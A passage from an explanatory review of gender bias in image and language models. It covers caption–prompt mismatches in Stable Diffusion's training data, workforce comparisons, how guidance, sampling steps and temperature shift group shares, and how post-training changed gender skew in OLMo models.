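| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Finally, the team removed the mismatch altogether by using the original captions as prompts, with ten images for each. Bias then grew by only 0.68 points. Much of this agreement with the training data was inevitable, because a model prompted for a "female mechanic" will nearly always draw a woman, and when a caption gave the gender, the output matched the training image 98% of the time. Captions without gender words are a more informative test, and for these bias grew by 2.05 points. Even this test is easy, since some of those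 captions contain hints such as "bearded", and the model had trained on the same captions.

### Why plain captions show fewer women

People tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned or implied the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Across the 62 occupations, captions used female words less often where women were more common in the images (a correlation of −0.46).

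Suppose a dataset has 500 images of mechanics, 100 of women and 400 of men. At those rates, the captions divide as follows.

| Captions | Women | Men | Women's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With gender words | 68 | 120 | 36% |
| Without gender words | 32 | 280 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 400 | 20% |

A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will draw women about 10% of the time when someone asks for "a mechanic", because mechanics in the data are more often men when the caption doesn't mention gender. The model has reproduced the data exactly, but it seems to have halved the share of women if you compare its output with the 20% in the whole dataset.

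We can separate the two effects. Let w be the proportion of captions with gender words, T₁ the women's share among those captions and T₀ their share among the rest. The training share T is a weighted average of T₁ and T₀, so the difference between the generated share G and the training share is

G − T = (G − T₀) − w(T₁ − T₀)

The first bracket compares plain prompts with plain captions. The second term exists only because the training share includes a kind of caption that the prompts leave out. In the example, G equals T₀, so the first bracket is zero and the second term accounts for the whole gap of about ten points.

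The paper's title alludes to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data. The comparison here can easily reverse too. If the model draws 14% women for "a mechanic", it has reduced the skew relative to the plain captions (10%) but amplified it relative to all the captions (20%). Seshadri's team call this a parallel with the paradox, though it differs from a textbook case because the prompts contain only one of the two subgroups.

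The share in plain captions is the better baseline for testing whether training distorted what the model learned, but the share in all captions is still better for testing whether the output portrays mechanics the way the dataset does.

### How much the mismatch explains

The mismatch explains a large part of the average gap, but the remainder depends heavily on the prompt. In the closest comparison, measured amplification for version 1.4 was 1.11 points with the "face" prompt and 3.06 with the "smiling" prompt, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. It was still statistically significant with the "portrait" prompt, at 8.72 points, and the "at work" prompt, at 4.05. Wording can change the result for a single occupation by more than any of these averages. Version 1.4 drew women in 9% of portrait photos of attorneys and 65% of photos of attorneys at work.

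Gender words in captions can't explain the results for some individual occupations, such as mechanics. Women made up 17.6% of the real training images of mechanics, which implies a share of about 9% among those with plain captions. In the images Version 1.4 generated, the share was far below that with the first three prompts (1.6%, 0% and 0.2%) and far above it with the "at work" prompt (35.3%).

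Some of the remaining gap may come from the text encoder, which Stable Diffusion takes from CLIP. Seshadri and colleagues could not isolate its contribution, because CLIP's training data are not public.

The average also leaves out occupations whose majority reversed between the data and the output. For the "face" prompt in version 1.4, this removed 14 of the 62 occupations. The share of women among surgeons, for example, rose from 30% in the training images to 82.5% in the generated ones, while among supervisors it fell from 65% to 18%. Five occupations, including author and dentist, reversed with every prompt in both versions, and the team had no explanation.

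With the 14 occupations put back, using the shares in the paper, the average distance from balance grows by 10.8 points from the data to the output, instead of 10.2. The bias-aligned share grows by only about 1 point, instead of 10.2, because the reversals nearly cancel the growth in the other occupations. The output was more lopsided than the data, but for this prompt it was, on average, barely more aligned with the data's stereotypes. This calculation uses all the captions, before any correction for wording.

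*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) later linked data and output for a much larger set of words. The researchers labelled the people in the entire dataset of about 400 million captioned images and calculated women's share of the images for thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". They then generated up to 100 usable images for each category with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. Differences in the data accounted for 64% of the variation in version 1.1's output and 63% in version 1.4's.

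The straight-line fit is good evidence that the data largely determine which categories skew toward men or women. It is weak evidence about amplification, because a model that doubled every category's distance from an even split would still fit a straight line perfectly. The team also counted captions with and without gender words together, so the mismatch between prompts and captions may explain some of the remaining variation. Both models learned from subsets of LAION-5B, which the team expected to be similar to the dataset they labelled.

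### What people actually type

A person who asks for "a photo of a mechanic" gets the larger skew even if captions explain it. Seshadri's team propose rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which might reduce the gap.

It is less clear how often people use such short prompts. Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, analysed 1.8 million prompts that early users of Stable Diffusion had typed on Discord, a chat platform. The median prompt was 23 words long, much longer than those in most bias studies. About 2.4 million of the 14 million images in the collection came from prompts with a word such as "woman" or "guy". We can't assume the other images came from underspecified prompts about people, since some prompts would have asked for landscapes, objects or named characters. These users were also enthusiasts, and probably wrote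 more elaborate prompts than the general public does.

A longer prompt does not necessarily weaken a stereotype if it doesn't specify gender. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated settings, such as a doctor examining a patient or exercising in a park. They generated 66,240 images with four models, FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. The settings mostly changed the scenery and camera framing, while signs of gender and typical work clothes often stayed the same. For dancers, three of the four models generated only women in every type of setting.

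### What workforce comparisons can show

Most studies of image models compare the output with employment statistics and don't examine the training data. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022; final version 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with US workforce figures for 2021. All the flight attendants, nurses and housekeepers in the images were women. The model also drew 99% of software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white.

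CLIP labeled each face by assigning it to the group whose average embedding was nearest. This method forces every face into a category, and the labels weren't independent of the generator because Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP. Still, the results for nurses and housekeepers were close to those of Seshadri's team, who used the same prompt with version 1.4 and found that 100% of the nurses and 99% of the housekeepers were women.

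Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, extended the workforce comparison to four generations of Stable Diffusion. They used five prompts to generate 100 images for each of 20 occupations with each model, then subtracted women's share of the US workforce from their share of the images.

| Model | Average gap for women (points) | Gap in historically female jobs (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
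| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −27.1 | −41.1 | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −27.6 | −39.8 | 31.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | −31.2 | −45.9 | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | −20.4 | −26.0 | 29.1 |

Women appeared less often in images from the newer Stable Diffusion XL than in those from the two older models. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's output was closest to the workforce figures, but it was about as lopsided as version 1.5's.

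These gaps measure a tilt toward men more than a strengthening of stereotypes. The gap was largest in jobs that women dominate, where a stronger stereotype would have produced more women. Women made up 31% of the hair stylists that Stable Diffusion XL generated, compared with 92% of those in the workforce. Because the workforce share of women averages almost 50% across the 20 occupations, comparing the images with an even split in every job would have given nearly the same average gap.

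The size of the gaps is also in doubt. Gupta and Brown found that 35% of the nurses in version 1.5's images were men, while Seshadri and colleagues found no men with any of their four prompts. The prompts differed, but the labelling may be the main reason. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, and kept every image, whereas Seshadri's team discarded unclear ones. If all the nurses in Gupta and Brown's images were women, DeepFace labelled only 65% of them correctly. Applying that rate to every occupation would raise women's overall share in version 1.5 from 23% to about 35% and cut the average gap from 27 points to about 15. One of the two researchers checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is some evidence against such a large error, though the sample is small.

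The study's workforce figures also have problems, because some combine occupations with very different shares of women. The 46% figure for "cleaner" averages janitors, about 29% of whom are women, and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are. "Scientist" includes physicists, at about 20%, and psychologists, at about 75%.

Even with perfect labels and job categories, we wouldn't know what causes the gap. For a few occupations, we can split it into the difference between the workforce and the training data and the difference between the training data and the generated images. To do this, we combine Gupta and Brown's workforce figures with the training and generated shares from Seshadri's study. The table uses the "face" prompt in version 1.5.

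| Occupation | Women in workforce | Women in training images | Women in generated images | Training minus workforce | Generated minus training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | 9% | 30% | 21% | +21 | −9 |
| Scientist | 48% | 33% | 23% | −15 | −10 |
| Chief executive | 31% | 15% | 1% | −16 | −14 |
| Teacher | 74% | 63% | 79% | −11 | +16 |

More than half of the 25-point shortfall for scientists was already present in the training images. For pilots, the output had more women than the workforce but fewer than the training data, so a comparison with the workforce can't show even the direction of the model's effect. The figures in the last column still include the mismatch between captions and prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of training either.

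The comparison also depends on the choice of country. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five models, including Midjourney v6.1, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev, with German employment statistics and found no overall increase in gender bias. In technical and engineering jobs, all the models except Playground v2.5 showed a smaller male majority than the German workforce. However, the job categories matched only roughly, and one of the five German prompt types used the feminine form of the job title, which specifies a woman. If the comparison included those prompts, it overstated women's share.

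Claims about progress also depend on what "bias" refers to. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) prompted models with 100 random objects and measured things such as whether extra objects appeared in the picture. They reported that general-purpose models had become less biased over time. That trend isn't direct evidence about gender bias, although it seems to contradict Gupta and Brown.

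### Commercial models

Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so most studies of these models compare the output with the workforce or an even split. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested models including GPT Image 1, Imagen 4 and Grok 2 in July and August 2025. Each model received 75 prompts that didn't specify gender, split equally among stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs and jobs with no strong stereotype.

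In stereotypically male jobs, men made up 93% of the images and 81% of the US workforce. In jobs with no stereotype, they made up 68% of the images and 50% of the workforce. In stereotypically female jobs, they made up 22.5% of the images and 17% of the workforce, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper describes this last difference as a shortage of men in the images, but its own averages imply a surplus. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the evaluation software. He obtained the workforce figures by asking four language models to look them up, so those figures are less reliable than ones taken directly from official tables.

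The models varied widely. Runway's Gen-4 exaggerated stereotypes the most, drawing men in 96% of the images for male jobs and 4% for female jobs. These imbalances cancelled out, leaving its images close to balanced overall, with men in 47%. By Contreras's calculation, its average distance from an even split was 44% greater than the workforce's, while that of Amazon's Nova Canvas was 59% smaller. Contreras suspects that the better results come mostly from hidden steps that rewrite the user's prompt or filter the images. Each model made only 25 images for each type of job, so one image changes a share by four percentage points.

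*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports a small test of prompt wording in Midjourney. The researchers generated one image for each of 67 occupations by naming the job and another by describing what the person does. Men appeared in 82% of the images from job titles and 66% of those from descriptions. Klassert and colleagues also found less skew, on average, when a prompt described the job or asked for a group of workers than when it named a single worker. An audit that uses only job titles may therefore overstate the skew in images generated from fuller descriptions.

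Wording matters even when a prompt doesn't mention a job. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with the versions of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image available in January 2026, using four near-synonyms for a person. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time for "a human being", 64% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". Gemini drew women in 94% of its images, and in at least 86% for every wording. Balestrio also used DeepFace, which labelled 99% of Gemini's images for "a person" as women, so the program can recognise women in at least some kinds of image. It may do better on realistic portraits than on the smaller workplace images in Gupta and Brown's study.

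## How sampling settings change the bias of a fixed model

A text-to-image model can produce more or fewer images of women for the same prompt without any change to its trained network, because the result also depends on the sampler, the program that calls the network repeatedly to turn noise into an image. When Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of sampling steps, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%.

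### From noise to an image

Let x be the current image and σ (sigma) the amount of noise in it. The sampler starts with pure noise at a high σ. At each step, the network takes x and returns D, its best guess at the clean image. In the simplest samplers, the next image is

x′ = D + (σ′/σ)(x − D)

where σ′ is the next, lower noise level. If σ falls from 10 to 8, the image moves a fifth of the way toward D. The network then makes a new guess from the new image, and the process repeats until no noise is left.

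The user can choose the number of steps. Ideally, the guess would change continuously as the image changed, but most samplers update it only once or twice per step, so long steps cause numerical errors.

The user can also choose whether to add fresh noise during sampling. A noisy sampler might raise σ from 10 to 11 by adding random noise, then denoise the image down to 8. A sampler that adds none is deterministic, so the starting noise completely determines the final image.

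In theory, neither the sampler's noise nor its step size affects the share of women. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, explain that deterministic and noisy samplers produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, assuming a perfect network and tiny steps. Any effect of these two settings must therefore come from errors. Guidance, by contrast, changes the distribution by design.

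### How guidance reweights groups

Guidance acts on the score, (D − x)/σ², which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. As *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) recounts, the first version needed a separate classifier, trained to recognise the requested class in noisy images. Ho and Salimans then found a way to do without one. Their method, classifier-free guidance, hides the prompt from the network in some of the training examples, so that the network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. During sampling, the program computes both scores and combines them:

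guided score = (1 + w) × conditional score − w × unconditional score

Only the conditional score uses the prompt. When the guidance scale w is 0, the sampler uses the conditional score alone. A higher w pushes the image further in the direction from the unconditional score toward the conditional one. Many papers and programs add one to w, so that 1 means no guidance. Stable Diffusion 1.5's default of 7.5 is on that scale and corresponds to w = 6.5 in the formula above.

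We can see what this does to proportions in an idealised case. A score is the slope of a log-probability, so multiplying scores amounts to raising probabilities to a power. If images differ only in which group b they show, guidance for a prompt y makes each group's share proportional to

p(b|y) × (p(b|y) / p(b))^w

Here p(b|y) is the group's share with the prompt and p(b) is its base rate, the share without a prompt. Suppose men are 75% of the engineers and 50% of people in general. At w = 1, men get a weight of 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 and women get 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so men's share rises from 75% to 90%. At w = 2, it rises to 96.4%.

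But if men are 90% of people in general, both groups get a weight of 0.625 at w = 1, and men's share of the engineers falls to 50%.

| Men's base rate | Men among engineers, w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Guidance therefore exaggerates what distinguishes a class from the average, which isn't always the trait most of its members have. In the last row, most engineers are men, but the share of men is lower than among everyone else, so guidance increases the share of women.

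### Where the formula fails

Real guided sampling follows this formula only approximately. One reason is that images differ in many ways besides the group, and guidance exaggerates those differences too. Another is that the formula reweights finished images, while the sampler reweights noisy ones at every step.

*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the difference between reweighting clean images and reweighting noisy ones. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two clean images, whose probabilities of matching the prompt are 0.9 and 0.1. At w = 1, guidance squares these probabilities. Reweighting the clean images gives the noisy image a weight equal to the average of the squares, (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while reweighting the noisy image directly gives it the square of the average, 0.5² = 0.25.

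Jiang and Ma found the exact distribution of the images that deterministic samplers produce under guidance. It is the idealised formula, applied to whole images, multiplied by a correction that makes an image less likely if its conditional and unconditional scores differed strongly during sampling. Samples from a toy model with known scores closely matched their prediction. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes an earlier counterexample by Bradley and Nakkiran that uses Gaussian distributions, where guided sampling provably does not produce the distribution that the formula predicts.

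The formula can even predict a change in the wrong direction. In the ten-colour digits that Roos's team used, 90% of the nines had a grey background, compared with about 10% of all digits. The formula implies that strong guidance would make nearly every nine grey, but at w = 12 grey nines disappeared from the team's samples. Roos and colleagues suggest that guidance pushed the backgrounds away from the average colour, which is close to grey, and toward pure colours such as red and blue. They therefore switched to a version with two colours, red and green, to study guidance.

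### What guidance does in practice

Still, there is good evidence for the formula's main prediction, that the direction depends on the base rate. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on red and green digits, with red's share rising from 20% to 80% across the ten digits. Without guidance, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about two percentage points. The gap widened with guidance, and about two thirds of the change came between the two lowest settings.

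The team then guided this model separately with two classifiers, one trained on the same data and the other on data with the colour shares reversed. The classifiers moved the colour shares in the generated images in opposite directions. Since the diffusion model was the same both times, its own majority colour can't have determined the direction.

Kim's team also tested Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 on 100 combinations of occupation and prompt wording. If the formula is right, guidance should lower women's share in occupations below the base rate and raise it in those above. The dividing line was at 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2, so guidance tended to make even an occupation with 55% women more male. The team infer that both models generate more women than men when given no prompt. To check, they shifted the embedding of the empty prompt toward "male", and the dividing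 lines moved to 52% and 50%. This is stronger evidence than the original pattern because the team changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect.

In FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96% of the cases where that majority was male, but in only 40% of the cases where it was female. This difference may explain part of the tilt toward men that Gupta and Brown found in Stable Diffusion 3, but it can't explain the larger tilt they found in version 1.5, where the dividing line was below 50% and guidance should, if anything, have favoured women in balanced occupations.

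As the guidance setting w went from 0 to 4 in FLUX.2, women's share of an occupation varied by 15.9 points on average. Changing the guidance can also undo a correction for bias. One version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for balance at the default setting, varied by 19.3 points across the five settings Kim's team tried. They reduced the variation to 9.4 points by adjusting the empty prompt for each occupation.

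The pattern is less regular with more than two groups. In a count of four racial groups in Stable Diffusion 3's images, higher guidance increased the majority's share for some occupations and reduced it for others. The paper's introduction describes higher guidance as increasing the majority's share, but its appendix correctly treats that increase as a special case.

Guidance affects how a model depicts each group as well as how often. *Strike a POSE* (2026) scored the gap between depictions of men and women. Doubling the guidance scale raised the score from 0.41 to 0.60 in FLUX.1 and from 0.51 to 0.57 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Increasing the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40 also raised the score in Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 0.42 to 0.54.

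### Below and above the dataset's level

Roos and colleagues varied guidance, steps and noise while keeping each trained model fixed. They used the coloured digits, a variant of them with separate colours on the left and right halves of the background, a set of faces called BFFHQ, and Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each setting, they calculated ρ, the share of bias-aligned images averaged over the classes. A program labelled each digit's background with the nearest assigned colour. For faces, they asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, whether the person was male.

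On the two-colour digits, the same model could reduce or amplify the bias, depending on the guidance strength. In one experiment, 90% of the training images had the colour assigned to their digit. Among generated images, the share was below 90% at low guidance and above 90% at high guidance.

The exact values are less certain for some of the digit experiments, because the team computed the unconditional score by averaging the conditional ones, weighted by how common each class was in the training set. The correct weights depend on the noisy image. If the image already looks like a three, the score for threes should count more. Fixed weights are accurate only when noise hides the digit almost completely, so these runs approximated standard guidance.

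The results for faces have a bigger problem, because the paper gives two different values for the bias in BFFHQ, a dataset in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The share of images that fit this pattern (the bias-aligned share) is 95% in the paper's description but 99.5% in some of its figure captions. *BiaSwap* (2021) introduced the dataset with 19,200 training images. *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024) and *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) both report that only 0.5% of the images, or about 96, go against the pattern, so 99.5% is the right value for the standard version.

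Whether these results show amplification depends on the ρ of the training data. In one experiment, ρ for the generated faces rose with the number of sampling steps but stayed between about 93% and 96%. Roos's team compared these values with 95% and reported that bias was reduced at few steps and amplified at many. If the model was trained on the standard dataset, which has a higher ρ than any of these values, bias was reduced at every step count. But the team may have built a less biased version of the dataset for this experiment, and then their reading is correct.

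The guidance experiment on faces used a baseline of 99.5%, which leaves almost no room for amplification. Even a model that drew only young women and old men would exceed that baseline by just half a percentage point. The face results are therefore good evidence that the settings change the bias, but weak evidence that they raise it above the level in the data. The digit results are better evidence of amplification because the researchers controlled the colours themselves.

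### Steps and injected noise

When the sampler injected noise, bias on the ten-colour digits increased with the number of sampling steps, with ρ rising from below the dataset's 90% to above it. Without injected noise, the number of steps made almost no difference. Injecting more noise also increased ρ. The pattern was the same with a second noisy sampler and on the digits with two background colours.

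Noise affected the final share mainly when it was injected between σ = 40 and σ = 5, in samplers that started at σ = 80. The team's explanation is that the background colour is still undecided at the highest noise levels and already settled at the lowest. In the sequences they examined, they could guess the final colour of six of the ten digits from about σ = 15, when the image still looked like noise.

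In Stable Diffusion, by contrast, the number of steps mattered even with a deterministic sampler. Men's share of the lawyers rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women's share fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain this change. The team used at least 673 images for every setting with this sampler, and even with 673, the 95% confidence interval around 98.7% would run from about 97.5% to 99.4%.

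Labelling errors are harder to rule out. Images made in very few steps are of lower quality, and LLaVA could produce a change of four points by misreading some of them. LLaVA's gender labels stayed reliable when the team added noise to real faces from BFFHQ. That is reassuring, but LLaVA may make different mistakes on badly generated images than on noisy photographs.

Much of the change came at low step counts. In Roos and colleagues' conference slides, men were already 98% of the lawyers at 50 steps. An automated score of image quality levelled off early, while men's share kept rising. Stopping when the score levelled off would give slightly more women with little loss of quality, but the output would still be overwhelmingly male. The experiment covered only one occupation and one prompt, and it can't show amplification without men's share of lawyers in the training data for comparison.

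### Why might more noise increase bias?

Roos and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that any departure from the deterministic path, including injected noise, would produce more of the rare images. They explain the results with a hypothesis about trajectories, the paths that images follow from noise to the finished picture.

They suggest that with few sampling steps, early numerical errors push some images off a path toward the majority, and later steps turn these into good images of the minority. Injected noise can make an image jump from one path to another. Most paths lead to the majority, so they assume that jumps to a majority path are more likely.

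The second part of this explanation is incomplete. Suppose that 90 of 100 images are heading for the majority. If 1% of them jump to the minority and 9% of the other ten jump to the majority, 0.9 images move each way on average and the shares don't change. A perfect noisy sampler keeps this balance because it produces the same distribution as a perfect deterministic one. Unequal jump rates therefore cause amplification only if something also upsets the balance, such as errors in the network's predictions.

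Another possible explanation, given in the slides, is that injected noise corrects early numerical errors. This could explain why ρ rises from below the dataset's level toward it, but not why ρ goes past that level, because correcting errors should bring the output closer to the data. It also doesn't fit the small models well, because the number of steps had almost no effect in them without injected noise. If numerical errors were lowering ρ there, more steps should have raised it.

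### Temperature in language models

Lowering a language model's temperature also amplifies its bias. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7, which turns a 75/25 choice between "he" and "she" into about 83/17. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, makes it 100/0.

For a choice between two words, guidance with a 50% base rate has the same effect as lowering the temperature. The 83% above corresponds to w = 0.43. But the effect of temperature does not depend on the base rate. If men were 90% of all the people in a model's texts, a temperature of 0.7 would still raise men's share of the engineers from 75% to 83%, while guidance would lower it.

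Low temperature favours the most likely token, which doesn't always belong to the group with the higher total probability. Suppose a model naming an engineer gives "John" a probability of 45% and divides the other 55% equally among eleven women's names. At a temperature of 0.7, men's share rises from 45% to about 68%, and greedy decoding always picks "John". A group can therefore lose share just because its members have more varied names.

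### Which settings show what the model learned?

Sampling from a language model at a temperature of 1, without excluding any tokens, reproduces the model's learned distribution.

A diffusion model has no such default. Roos and colleagues' convention is to use a very large number of steps, but their digit experiments show that this isn't quite enough. Even with many steps, the deterministic and noisy samplers gave different shares for the same network. They would agree if the network were perfect, but its errors affect the two processes differently. What we say the model learned therefore depends on which process we choose to solve exactly.

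Another approach is to examine the network's scores instead of counting samples. Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh (2026), in *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, trained a diffusion model on a toy dataset with two clusters, containing 10% and 90% of the data. They then estimated how heavily the network's overall score weighted each cluster, and got 12% and 88%. These figures are close to the data, but their formula uses the same fixed weights that Roos's team used for some of the digits. The weights match the groups' shares only when noise hides which group an image belongs to. Even a correct estimate at that noise level wouldn't establish the final proportions, because errors at lower noise levels can still change them.

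The best sampling settings depend on the purpose of the measurement. To test whether a model learned a distorted version of its training data, researchers should turn guidance off, use enough steps for the result to stabilise, and report results from both a deterministic and a noisy sampler. Without guidance, images from large models are often poor, which makes them harder to label. To measure the bias that users see, researchers should use the same settings as those users.

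Models have different default guidance scales, which makes their bias harder to compare. In Kim and colleagues' list of defaults, the guidance scale w is 6.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3 for FLUX.2. If a newer model looks less biased at its default, the cause may be better training or weaker guidance.

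## From text corpus to language model output

Researchers need a language model's training text to find out whether the model has amplified a skew in it, but most companies keep that text private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its OLMo models. In a study first posted in November 2024 and later revised, Thaler and colleagues compared the training text and output of an early OLMo model, OLMo 7B, for 220 occupations. The model was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of the Dolma corpus.

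### Women in Dolma and in OLMo's output

The team tested the base model and two fine-tuned versions of it. OLMo 7B SFT had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and OLMo 7B Instruct had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers.

Each version received 23 prompts per occupation, some neutral and some describing a good or bad worker. The team sampled responses in four ways: at a temperature of 1, at a temperature of 0.7, from only the 40 most likely tokens, and from only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. With 50 responses for every combination, the total is about 3 million texts. (The revised paper gives a total of over 16 million, which doesn't match its own description of the experiment.) A program labelled a text as female if it contained words like "she" and no male ones, and as male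 in the opposite case. It discarded texts with both or neither.

In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

| | Average change in women's share since the corpus (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma corpus | – | 25 |
| OLMo 7B (base) | −8.5 | 35 |
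| OLMo 7B SFT | +10.5 | 21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | +27.1 | 25 |

The first column is the signed difference, which the paper calls "amplification" when it is positive. But most occupations in Dolma lean male, so the base model's −8.5 is the value that shows amplification in the usual sense. The second column confirms that the base model's output was more lopsided than the corpus.

Instruction tuning reversed the gender skew. OLMo 7B SFT was somewhat closer to an even split between men and women than the corpus. OLMo 7B Instruct showed women as the majority in most occupations, so its average distance from an even split was exactly the same as the corpus's.

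Women's share increased much more in some types of work than in others. From the corpus to Instruct's output, it rose by about 51 percentage points in architecture and engineering (from roughly 19% to 70%) and 52 in the sciences, but only 10 in construction (from 13% to 23%) and 7 in installation and repair. Most manual jobs that were male-dominated in the corpus remained so in the output.

Across occupations, women's share in the base model's output correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, but the correlation was moderate to low for the tuned models. Adding 27 points to every occupation's share would not have changed the correlation, so tuning must also have changed the differences between occupations.

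Thaler's team concluded that prompts and decoding settings had little practical effect because together they explained only 0.7% to 2.7% of the variation in women's share. But the percentage of variation explained is a poor guide to the size of an effect. Suppose women's share varies between occupations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and one of two settings raises it by five points in every occupation. The choice of setting would explain only about 1.5% of the variation, although five points is more than half of the gap between the corpus and the base model. We know from the arithmetic of temperature that a setting can shift shares by this much.

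### Problems with counting words

The program that labelled the output could have created part of the gap. Suppose a model writes 50 stories about women and 50 about men. 40% of the women's stories mention a husband, father or son, and 20% of the men's mention a wife, mother or daughter. After the program discards these mixed texts, 30 stories about women and 40 about men remain. Women's share falls from 50% to 43%, nearly as large a drop as the base model's, although the model wrote the same number of stories about each group. These rates are invented, and the real ones might push the share in the other direction. The corpus counts would not have the same error, because the team counted words within single sentences of the corpus.

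Some texts contain no gendered words. Gadhia and colleagues, who studied the later OLMo 3, found that 15.9% of its stories about people of a stated gender were in the first person and used no gendered pronouns. They instead used a language model to classify each worker's gender, and its judgment matched the stated gender 90.5% of the time.

The baseline may also be affected by the same kind of mismatch as the one between captions and prompts in image models. In Dolma's sentences, a worker's gender often appears before the job, as in "she became an engineer", whereas the prompts don't specify gender. Thaler's team didn't separate sentences where gender comes first from the rest, so we don't know how much of the 8.5 points is due to this mismatch.

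The base and tuned models also received different prompts. A base model only continues text, so it got openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". The tuned models got requests, many of which asked for a description of a specific person. The difference of 19 points between the base model and OLMo 7B SFT therefore reflects both training and prompt wording. SFT and Instruct received the same prompts, so the further difference of 16.6 points between them is good evidence that preference training made women more common in this model's output.

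### How post-training changes the skew

Gadhia's team generated their stories with the 7B version of OLMo 3 at four stages of training: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the 9,600 stories whose prompts left gender open, the odds that a worker was a woman rose at each stage, to 2.31 times the base model's odds after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

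Odds are the share of women divided by the share of men, and multiplying them has the largest effect, in percentage points, on balanced jobs. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises the share of women in an occupation from 50% to 76%, from 10% to 26%, or from 2% to only 6%. Women can therefore become much more common overall while carpenters and mechanics remain almost all men, as roughly happened in the stories.

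Most of the change came between the base model and the first fine-tuned one, again the step where the prompts changed. The 95% confidence intervals for the three later stages overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62), so the steady rise across those stages may be partly due to chance. But in the older OLMo, the step with unchanged prompts had a large effect.

It isn't clear what caused the increase. Thaler's team didn't examine the fine-tuning data, but Gadhia's did. In about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. We wouldn't expect either pattern to double the odds of a female worker. But these counts don't rule out the data as the cause, because a few examples in which the model describes an invented person might affect it more than millions of incidental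 pronouns.

When the prompt stated the worker's gender, post-training affected stories about men and women differently. Stories about men became more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after fine-tuning and was not significant at the later stages. Counting how often each group appears would not show this difference.

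*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question with another kind of measure and found that post-training changes very little. The study covered more than 780 saved versions of models from several families. It mostly used pairs of sentences that differ in one term, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and checked which one the model assigned the higher probability. A score of 50% means no overall preference for the stereotype.

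In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in about the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. The preference was stronger, from early in training, for pairs whose stereotyped words occurred together unusually often in the corpus. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports correlations between corpus and output for political bias as well.

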